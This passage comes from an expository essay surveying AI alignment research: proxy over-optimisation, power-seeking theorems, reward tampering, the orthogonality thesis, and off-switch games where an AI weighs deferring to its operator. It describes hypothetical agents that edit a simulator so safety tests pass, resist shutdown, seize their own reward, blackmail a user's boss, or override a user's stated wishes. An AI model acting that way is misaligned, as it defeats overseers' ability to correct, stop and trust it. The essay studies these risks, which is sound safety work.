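At first, people gain whenever the robot does. After the second row, every further gain in the proxy does people more harm than good, and the last 0.1 leaves them almost 2 worse off. A robot too clumsy to get past the second row would serve people better than one that could reach the fourth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar rise and fall when they optimised an agent against a learned proxy, though *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a fixed reward model stood in for human judges.

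Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. They also prove that total value can fall below any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. This second theorem holds exactly when, for any level of value, the achievable states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that total value cannot stay up while one attribute goes to infinity or minus infinity. The condition fails if people value well-being and revenue equally and the robot can trade well-being for revenue one for one without limit, because total value then never changes. In the content example, the loss stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity and well-being below zero would free no more resources.

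The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that the robot optimises it to the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can benefit from the robot if they periodically update the proxy to suit the current state of the world.

That robot has no beliefs, so the model shows what optimisation does but doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the role of knowledge. It describes a humanoid robot whose untrained network picks its movements. The robot falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that understood its environment and pursued an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, probably with catastrophic results.

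They also describe an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would get almost no software changes accepted.

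Marklund and colleagues prove that a fully informed agent can safely pursue a fixed goal about outcomes only if the goal contains a minimum amount of information about what people want. This minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer. It also grows as it becomes harder to predict which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, because the goal must then include a longer list of safe fallbacks.

This minimum depends on quantities that are hard to estimate. If the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01, and even the most reachable outcome can be reached only one time in a million, the formula from Marklund and colleagues gives about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical digital photograph contains. They expect a far larger figure, since they suppose that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that a goal might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

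The basic proof also assumes that you can't infer anything from how people feel about one outcome about how they feel about any other. This is implausible, because people usually feel much the same about similar outcomes. An extended version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes, but not between groups. A system that had learned human values in detail could presumably generalise more widely, so it might need much less information from its designers. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether their result applies to the many systems that stop learning before deployment, since these may not explicitly optimise anything.

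Under these assumptions, limiting an agent's capabilities can make a flawed goal useful. The same assumptions imply that, however little information a designer can provide, some proxy pursued with limited optimisation does better than an agent with no information.

### Power as a means to almost any goal

Even a harmless-sounding goal can give an agent dangerous instrumental goals. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), lists staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it as goals that help achieve almost any other goal. Good's theorem explains why learning is on the list. A better world model also makes self-protection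 more likely, because an agent has to predict a threat before it can deliberately prevent it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, state part of this argument mathematically. They fix an environment with a finite number of states and ask what behaviour would be best under different reward functions. A state's power is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of ½. A state from which the agent can choose between two states that it can never leave has a power of ⅔, because that is the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

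Suppose a robot can end up shut down or in one of nine rooms, and each of these ten endings carries a different reward. If we shuffle the rewards among the endings in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the shuffles. In the rest, a robot that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. When one set of long-run options contains a copy of another, the general theorem shows that at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as the smaller.

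The theorem depends on counting every shuffle equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A designer could deliberately choose one of the exceptions, though Turner and colleagues add that these may be hard to specify.

The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. A policy is optimal only if it fits the real environment, so the theorem describes behaviour that a reward-maximising planner would approach as its world model improved. It doesn't show that training produces such planners. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies, but he has also argued that trained systems don't generally aim at reward.

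Some philosophers question whether an AI would seek the kinds of power that people expect. Money, computers and political influence look useful to people, but a system that understood the world through different concepts might ignore them. Its behaviour would then be harder to predict but no safer, because it might find kinds of power that nobody is guarding. Whatever concepts it used, an accurate model of its own situation would also have to include its operators' ability to shut it down.

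Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that agents that learn their goals from reward pose a related danger. Suppose a water company sends its control system a high number whenever the taps are running. The system might conclude that its goal is to keep the taps running or that its goal is to receive the high number. Both hypotheses fit its past data. If it feeds itself a high number while the taps are dry, it receives that number, as the second hypothesis predicts. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute that hypothesis, so better data won't remove the system's incentive to take control of its own reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that, under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy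 and leave them none for growing food.

The first of six assumptions Cohen identifies behind the argument is that the agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, so in this argument the danger requires a good world model. Critics object that a trained agent may not be trying to maximise reward. Cohen responds in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what produces reward and then do it. He concludes that an agent that excels in many settings must be able to pursue reward deliberately, and he expects it to discover that the same strategy works elsewhere.

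An agent can know how to get reward without wanting it. A commenter on Cohen's essay compares such an agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but declines them because they would change his goals. Cohen's argument therefore applies only to systems that learned to seek reward in training.

### Resources and opposition

An agent may know how to do something without having the means to do it. Suppose guards at the town's pump house stop 80% of even the best-planned attempts to cut off the water, and a foiled attempt does as much harm as a blunder. Then, in the model with $H=100$ and $h=10$, $q$ can't exceed 0.2 however accurate the agent is, so its expected harm can't exceed 28.

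Cohen accepts a limit of this kind, writing that taking over the world appears to be hard. He doesn't expect merely human-level AI to threaten human survival except by helping to build something more advanced. To threaten human survival, a system would have to withstand every attempt to shut it down, including attacks with conventional weapons.

When an agent faces opposition, accuracy can also reduce harm without changing the agent's goal, because an agent that correctly expects to fail may not try. Suppose the agent values success at +100 and failure at −50, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one in three. If the true chance is 20% but an overconfident agent believes it is 50%, the agent goes ahead, and the expected harm is 28 units. A calibrated agent leaves the valve alone. But if it learns that only one guard works on Sunday nights, which raises its chance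 of success to 60%, it waits for Sunday, and the expected harm is 64 units.

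## Whether an AI that knew what is good would pursue it

So far, the agents in our examples have kept their final goals while their beliefs improved. Many philosophers have thought that people, in contrast, lose at least some of their desire to do something when they come to see it as wrong. If that were also true of machines, a sufficiently knowledgeable AI might correct its own goals, and the agent that wants the town's water off would drop that goal.

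### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He meant that almost any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, could be combined with almost any final goal. His full statement includes the qualifier "more or less", which allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

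People use the term "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The weakest is that a highly intelligent mind with a terrible goal could exist. A stronger claim is that such a mind would be no harder to build than a benevolent one. The strongest is that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Some people then treat a superintelligent AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. They conclude that disaster is almost certain, because very few of those goals would allow humans to survive.

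Critics complain that writers on AI risk argue for the weakest claim and then draw conclusions that need the strongest. The word "orthogonal" makes this easy to do, because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". The complaint is fair, because two traits can be correlated even if it is possible to have one without the other. For example, a seven-foot jockey is possible, but if you learn that a man is seven feet tall, you can be fairly sure he isn't a jockey.

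Bostrom claims only that a superintelligence could in principle have almost any goal. In a footnote he denies that it would be easy in practice to give it whatever goal one liked. He expects a machine that counts grains of sand to be easier to create than one with humanlike values. This expectation predates large language models, which learn from human writing, and it may be wrong about systems trained that way.

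If an AI could know what is good and still pursue harmful goals, then its knowledge does not guarantee benign goals. How likely it is to have harmful goals depends on how developers build and train it.

### Moral truth and the will to act on it

The opposing argument needs three premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A good enough reasoner would discover them.
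3. Anyone who grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Philosophers disagree about every premise. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of professional philosophers, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, and 35% favoured the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates. Someone who thought each of the three premises 60% likely, and independent of the others, should give the argument about a 22% chance of being sound.

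Moral anti-realists deny that there are truths of this kind. On one anti-realist view, calling cruelty wrong expresses opposition to it and doesn't report a fact. A system could then know every fact about cruelty without coming across anything that counted against it. (Anti-realists can oppose cruelty as firmly as anyone. Häggström, who is sceptical of realism, mentions that he argues about ethics almost daily.)

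Moral truths might also exist but be hard to find. Reasoning exposes contradictions among a person's beliefs, but a cruel outlook can be consistent. Checking predictions may not help either, because an AI that wrongly believes cruelty is permissible need not mispredict anything. This weakens the comparison with mathematics that defenders of the argument make. They point out that nobody can see or touch a prime number, yet an AI clever enough to take over the world would surely know a lot about primes, so perhaps it would find moral truths too. But arithmetic errors lead to bad forecasts and bridges that fall down, so training can correct them.

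The premise about motivation conflicts with Hume's view that reason cannot produce desires. On that view, believing that a bridge is unsafe keeps you off it only if you want to stay alive. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation. Externalists think the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as a wish to do the right thing, which most people have but someone could lack. Their standard example is the amoralist, who agrees that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal. Internalists reply that the amoralist doesn't really judge stealing to be wrong and only knows what other people call wrong.

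Suppose the agent that wants an outage concludes that cutting off the town's water would be wrong. An externalist can accept that it might shut the valve anyway. An internalist would say that if the agent isn't in the least reluctant, it hasn't really grasped that the act is wrong. That may be right, but the agent could still shut the valve, and its world model may still contain no errors, since, as we saw, an agent can predict people's reactions without sharing their values. The more an internalist requires for grasping a moral truth, the less reason we have to think that accurate prediction would be enough.

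Most internalists also allow that other motives can outweigh moral motivation, as when someone breaks a promise and feels bad about it. Good conduct would be guaranteed only if moral motivation always outweighed the rest. Bostrom argues that his thesis holds even if Hume was wrong, because an intelligent agent might have some other desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might never form those beliefs. A web essay, *the domain of orthogonality*, argues instead that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. That follows if no intelligent agent could miss or resist those truths, but each condition needs a separate argument.

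Even an AI that found the moral truth and acted on it might be bad for us. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that supposes pleasure is the only good. A superintelligence that did the right thing would then turn as much matter as it could into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would use ours as raw material.

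### Whether a general reasoner would revise its goals

An agent could reason well and still keep a goal that looks arbitrary. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all what he will feel on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be superb at predicting and planning.

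Defenders of moral convergence, the idea that very intelligent minds would come to share the same values, argue that a mind able to reason about anything would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. They think the same sort of insight would show it that paperclips aren't worth making for their own sake. Evolution shaped human minds for reproduction, they argue, yet people have used those minds to criticise desires that evolution gave them. They also argue that engineers can't simply write an overriding goal of making paperclips into a modern AI, because its goals emerge from training.

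This is a reason to think that a capable AI might question a strange goal, which would make a harmful AI less likely than the thesis might suggest, but it doesn't show that such a mind is impossible. People who reject a desire on reflection usually reject it because it clashes with other things they care about, and an AI might not care about those things. The point about training also applies to benign goals, because engineers who can't reliably make an AI love paperclips can't reliably make it kind either.

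Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize the argument that AI could wipe out humanity. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true, but of a different kind of intelligence. The premise about goals is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving goals that somebody else has set. The premise about control is true of general intelligence, which is the human kind to a greater degree and includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having.

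They then consider using the same kind of intelligence in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, it is no longer clear that the machine could have any goal, since a general reasoner could reconsider its goals. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see how the machine would become dangerous. Programs that play the board game Go already beat every human, but they are harmless because they have no information about anything beyond the board.

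Müller and Cannon imagine a much more powerful Go program that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a program that can reason about things so far outside the game couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that a Go-playing program could consider the idea that something matters more than winning, but that considering an idea is different from accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false ideas, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", then nothing matters more than winning, and a clever program will recognize that. If it means something like "reduces suffering", the program can agree that killing everyone would be worse and still not care, because its goal is to win at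 Go.

He also explains why an agent that reflects on its goal would usually keep it. The agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and its only standard is its present goal. If a paperclip maximiser considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will work out which goal leads to more paperclips, and that will nearly always be the one it already has.

Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular. He assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal of this kind, which anyone who accepts the three premises about moral truth would deny. Müller and Cannon point out that people revise their goals on reflection. But people have many conflicting goals, so they can use some to judge others. An AI with a similar mixture might revise its goals too, and the goals it ended up with would depend on the mixture it started with.

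Müller and Cannon conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument that superintelligence is dangerous, though they don't claim to have proved that a harmful one is impossible. They accept that purely instrumental AI, such as a system that predicts accurately and plans well for a goal it never questions, could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

Intelligence can also lead an agent to change its goals for reasons unrelated to ethics. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are likely to turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and makes its code easier for them to read. If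 it has a 10% chance of surviving to make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips with its old goal, and a 90% chance of surviving to make 500 tonnes with the new one, the change raises its expected output from 100 tonnes to 450.

The agent really does adopt the new goal, so it will keep its bargain even after it no longer fears its programmers. A clever agent can end up kinder than it began in this way, but only if other agents can partly observe its utility function and are strong enough for their reactions to matter. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change its goals. They also expect that fierce competition among many AIs would push all of them towards goals suited to survival, which are not necessarily kind.

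### Values that come with intelligence

In August 2026, Heylighen argued that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic for a different reason, namely that the two evolved together in living things. A bitter taste both warns an animal that a berry may be poisonous and makes the animal spit it out. Eyes pick out what might be food or a threat rather than recording a scene neutrally. What an organism learns about the world depends on what it needs to survive.

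This may well be true of animals, but a mind can be full of values that are not benign. A spider values catching flies, and its senses are tuned to help it do so. Heylighen himself holds that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he attributes wars, coups and poisonings to the instinct for dominance that natural selection produced.

He is more hopeful about language models because they have no such instincts and learned from authors who mostly accept ordinary morality. If you give a model the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly continue with a condemnation. If you ask it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it won't suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

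That is a good reason to expect decent behaviour by default from a system that only continues text. It is a weaker reason once developers train the system further by rewarding results, because it may then learn steps that few human authors would have recommended. Heylighen sees some danger of this sort. In one of his examples, an AI tries to save its user's job by searching for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he wants guardrails to prevent this.

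He also considers a developer who forces a model to maximise a single quantity. He argues that such a model would be less flexible and less creative, and would have too many possibilities to deal with if it tried to remove every obstacle. He calls it "astronomically unlikely" that it would become able to exterminate humanity. These are reasons to doubt that single-minded systems would be competent, and if they are right, the danger is less likely. But they don't rule out a mind that is both accurate and harmful, and a system could do a great deal of damage without removing every possible obstacle.

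### A curious machine

Musk's proposal to build a maximally curious AI avoids the dispute about moral truth. Shin reported that Musk thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined. An AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would therefore want to preserve us.

Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes Elon Musk's two reasons for preferring to make an AI maximally curious over teaching it right from wrong. First, anyone who programs morality into a machine has to decide whose morality to use. Second, a machine that has learned what is good has also learned the opposite, so a small change might flip it from one to the other. People call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's games.

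The proposal has some merit because destroying a complicated thing is usually irreversible. An agent that values knowledge but can't predict what it will want to study next therefore has a reason to preserve whatever it couldn't rebuild. A forest that took millions of years to evolve offers more to discover than the field that replaces it. An agent that cared only about paperclips wouldn't have this reason to preserve the forest.

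But curiosity is itself a final goal, which an accurate world model doesn't supply. Musk is choosing that goal for the AI and predicting that it would turn out to be benign, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, the AI would be benign because of the goal he chose.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that an AI curious about people would treat them well. He argues that being interested in something is different from caring about it. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then switch to simulations because they take fewer resources. It might also get bored with human flourishing. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy,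 well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they found out.

Musk's comparison with other planets is also too narrow, because a powerful AI would have more options than people or bare rock. It could use the matter and energy that keep us alive for anything it was able to build. We would be safe only if leaving us alone taught it more than every alternative, for as long as it existed. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

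His other objection is that developers might fail to produce the curiosity they intended. Suppose they reward an AI whenever it acts curiously. It uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test. But it might have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on the ones people find interesting. An AI with enough power could achieve that by destroying the solar system, since it would then know everything about what remained. If it were curious only about things that already exist, it might stop people from having children, because children would make the world more complicated.

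A mathematical definition of "interesting" doesn't obviously help. One candidate is the amount of information needed to describe a thing. A page of 2,000 random letters takes about 9,400 bits, because each letter is one of 26 equally likely possibilities. An equally long page of English prose takes perhaps a quarter of that, because a reader can guess much of it from what came before. The random page is therefore more interesting by this measure, and an AI that maximised the measure would prefer random noise to people.

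Alexander says that every AI company faces the problem of instilling the right goal, but that Musk's plan makes it harder to recover from a mistake. If an AI follows orders, its developers can order it to be curious and then order it to stop when it starts vivisecting people. If they build it to be curious above all, they can't undo that. Alexander finds little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard to oppose Nazism, and in his experience the training worked. If the effect were real, it would threaten Musk's plan too, by producing an AI that hated anything interesting.

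Alexander's scenarios show that a curious AI could find us fascinating and still treat us terribly. They are not forecasts, and they don't show that a curious AI would be more dangerous than one with some other goal. Musk claims only that his approach makes a good outcome more probable. It might, but we can't estimate by how much from a comparison with Mars.

### What people do with moral knowledge

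If knowing what is right reliably led people to do it, we might expect ethicists to behave unusually well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and eating meat, and checked some answers against direct measures of behaviour. Among the ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and the three groups did not differ detectably on this. The ethicists did not behave unequivocally better on any of the eight matters.

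This counts against the idea that moral reflection reliably improves behavior. It is weaker evidence about moral knowledge, because ethicists disagree and can't all be right. An internalist could add that the meat-eating ethicists may have felt some reluctance, which is all that most versions of internalism predict.

Psychopaths come closer to the amoralist in philosophers' examples. Clinicians use the term for people with shallow emotions, little remorse and a history of antisocial behaviour. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital with 35 men who had no criminal record. Each man answered 21 dilemmas about harming someone for a greater benefit. Seven were impersonal, such as whether to flip a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other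 14 were personal, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.81). The men also rated the importance of rules such as keeping promises and not stealing. The psychopaths averaged 276 points, the other offenders 290 and the men without a record 286, and these differences were not significant either. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care.

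The study is too small to support so firm a conclusion. With groups of 14 and 35, a standard test is likely to detect a difference only if it is very large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The psychopaths were more willing to accept harm in 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, and in four of those the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. The dilemmas also used the wording "Would you", which concerns what someone would choose, not what is right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that psychopathic traits were associated with different answers about what people would choose, but not about what is right.

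Other research partly supports the conclusion. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) noted that studies of explicit moral judgement had not found consistent deficits in psychopaths. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled the available studies and found only a weak link between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement.

Some studies do find gaps in what psychopaths understand. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential experiment by the psychologist James Blair, in which psychopathic patients struggled to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Cima and colleagues write that adult psychopaths typically judge wearing pyjamas to a restaurant to be as forbidden as hitting a waiter there, but they object that research on this distinction has relied on stories designed for children.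 Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, report three studies in which psychopathy impaired people's judgements about frightening others but barely affected their judgements about hurting them. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, finds that people with more psychopathic traits are consistently less sensitive to moral norms. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that the four components of psychopathy influence moral decisions in different directions, which may be why the results are mixed.

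Psychopaths seem to know most of what other people know about right and wrong, with some blind spots, particularly about fear. Externalists can cite how much psychopaths know, and internalists can cite the blind spots. Neither side can point to a perfect amoralist, someone who fully understands morality but doesn't care about it at all.

These findings about people may not apply to machines. The seven psychopaths in the Dutch study whose IQ scores were on file averaged 82, so the study can't show what a highly intelligent agent would do. An AI may also lack some of the causes of human failings. A professor who thinks eating meat is wrong may still eat it because he is hungry or because his friends are having steak, and neither reason would apply to an AI. Developers can also train a system to act on its moral judgements, and if a method for doing so worked, it would matter more than anything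 we can learn from professors.

Most people start with a capacity for sympathy and spend their childhoods learning to use it, yet their moral knowledge still guides their conduct unreliably. An AI might have moral knowledge without any such capacity. We also can't find out what it cares about just by asking it moral questions. Four of the 14 psychopaths in the Dutch study were being held for murder, and their answers about promises and stealing were close to those of men who had committed no crime.

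## Uncertainty as a brake on harmful action

Even a very accurate system will be unsure about some things, and researchers have looked for ways to use that uncertainty to restrain it. In one design, an AI that doesn't know exactly what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. In another, a separate check blocks an action if any credible theory of the world predicts too high a risk of harm.

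### The off-switch game

A machine that is certain of its goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes an imaginary machine that tries to do whatever is best for a particular person but is unsure what she values.

Suppose such an AI runs a town's water supply and is considering closing a main tonight for repairs. It can go ahead without consulting the operator, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the repair and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. If the repair is worth $U$ to her, the payoffs are:

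| The AI's choice | If she would allow the repair | If she would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Propose and wait | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the AI thinks the repair is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$. An operator who never makes mistakes would allow the repair when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$. The AI therefore waits and has no reason to tamper with the switch.

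Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the operator is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse for the AI than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the act could be good or bad. They compare the result to Good's theorem, since the operator's decision gives the AI evidence about what she wants and the AI loses nothing by waiting for it. The comparison holds only if her decision depends on what is good for her. If the switch went off at random, the AI would do better to decide for itself.

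Confidence weakens the incentive to wait. If the AI is 99% sure that the repair is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. Waiting is still better, but its advantage has fallen from 4 to 0.1.

### When the operator makes mistakes

Suppose the operator makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, whether the repair is good or bad. When the AI is 60% sure, waiting is now worth $0.6\times0.95\times10-0.4\times0.05\times10=5.5$, still much more than the 2 from acting. When better information makes it 99% sure, waiting is worth about 9.4 and acting is worth 9.8, so the AI stops deferring and closes the main without asking.

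These figures follow a simple rule. If the AI thinks the repair is good with probability $p$, and the operator errs at rate $e$, acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and waiting is worth $10(p-e)$. Waiting is better only if $e$ is less than $1-p$, so the AI defers only while it is more likely than the operator to be wrong. Better data can bring $1-p$ close to zero without making the operator any less fallible.

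The AI needs to be more certain before acting alone when a mistake would do more harm. If the harm from a bad repair is 100 instead of 10, the AI still waits when it is 99% sure and stops waiting at about 99.5%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for the case in which the AI's beliefs about the act's value follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

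$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi$ measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing an act rises with its value to her, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is what the AI gains from her judgement, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. As the AI learns what she wants, $\sigma^2$ shrinks and the first term disappears, but the second remains if she sometimes makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error.

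An AI can be right to stop deferring to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) concludes that a robot with a perfect model of what people want can do better than one that obeys every order. But an AI that is confident and mistaken will also stop deferring, even though people most need to be able to switch it off in that case.

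Calibration helps because a calibrated AI that is 99% sure will be wrong only one time in a hundred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their simulations, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Making it less certain than that gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

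Even a very low error rate in a person's answers can be enough to make an AI stop deferring to them. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a user named Alice. By the assistant's estimate, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so there is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If more than about 1.2% of such answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. That error rate is plausible, because people sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves.

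Neth also points out that deferring to someone is different from learning from her. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading and Alice rejects the hotel. The assistant is then about 84% sure that she doesn't want it. If she does want it, the booking is worth 45 on average, and if she doesn't, it loses only 5, so booking still has a positive expected value. The assistant would choose to hear her answer and then book the hotel anyway. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which gives an agent a reason to listen but not a reason to obey.

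Designers might try to prevent this by making the assistant believe that people never give misleading answers. Neth replies that an AI with such a poor model of human psychology would be bad at many useful tasks. An accurate world model includes the fact that people make mistakes, which weakens the case for deferring to them.

An AI may also have reason to bypass a person who makes no mistakes, if it knows things that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

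| Operating system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user does best to allow the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75. The best plan therefore has the AI bypass the user half the time, even though they have exactly the same interests.

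Garber and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to defer to a human if it observes everything the human observes, and that it can always defer if the human observes everything the AI observes. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less often. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an AI of this general kind will never keep running when a vigilant overseer would ask it to stop. Two of these are that people don't request shutdown needlessly and that the AI knows what the overseer has observed.

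### Errors that more evidence won't correct

The off-switch game assumes that designers have correctly told the AI whose interests to serve and how to learn about them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens if they make a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a machine helps a person while working out what she wants.)

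In Carey's example, an act is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the AI value the disastrous outcome at +54. In the 5% of cases where the AI has this error and the act is disastrous, the AI goes ahead whatever the human orders. These cases subtract 2.5 from the game's expected value, more than all the other cases could add.

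A shutdown command doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it. Better evidence about the human doesn't help either, because the sign is wrong in every hypothesis the AI considers. If engineers hard-code the AI to obey the command, the human can order the safe act and then shut the AI down, which is worth 0.9 on average.

Hard-coding obedience to a shutdown command can also fail, because an AI that knows about the command may avoid any situation in which someone could give it. Carey considers giving the AI a large reward for shutting down, but even a properly working AI would then shut down and accomplish nothing. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, which still works if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

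The AI's model of human values might also omit something important. *Should Robots be Obedient?* finds that a robot whose model lacks features people care about obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. It recommends that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

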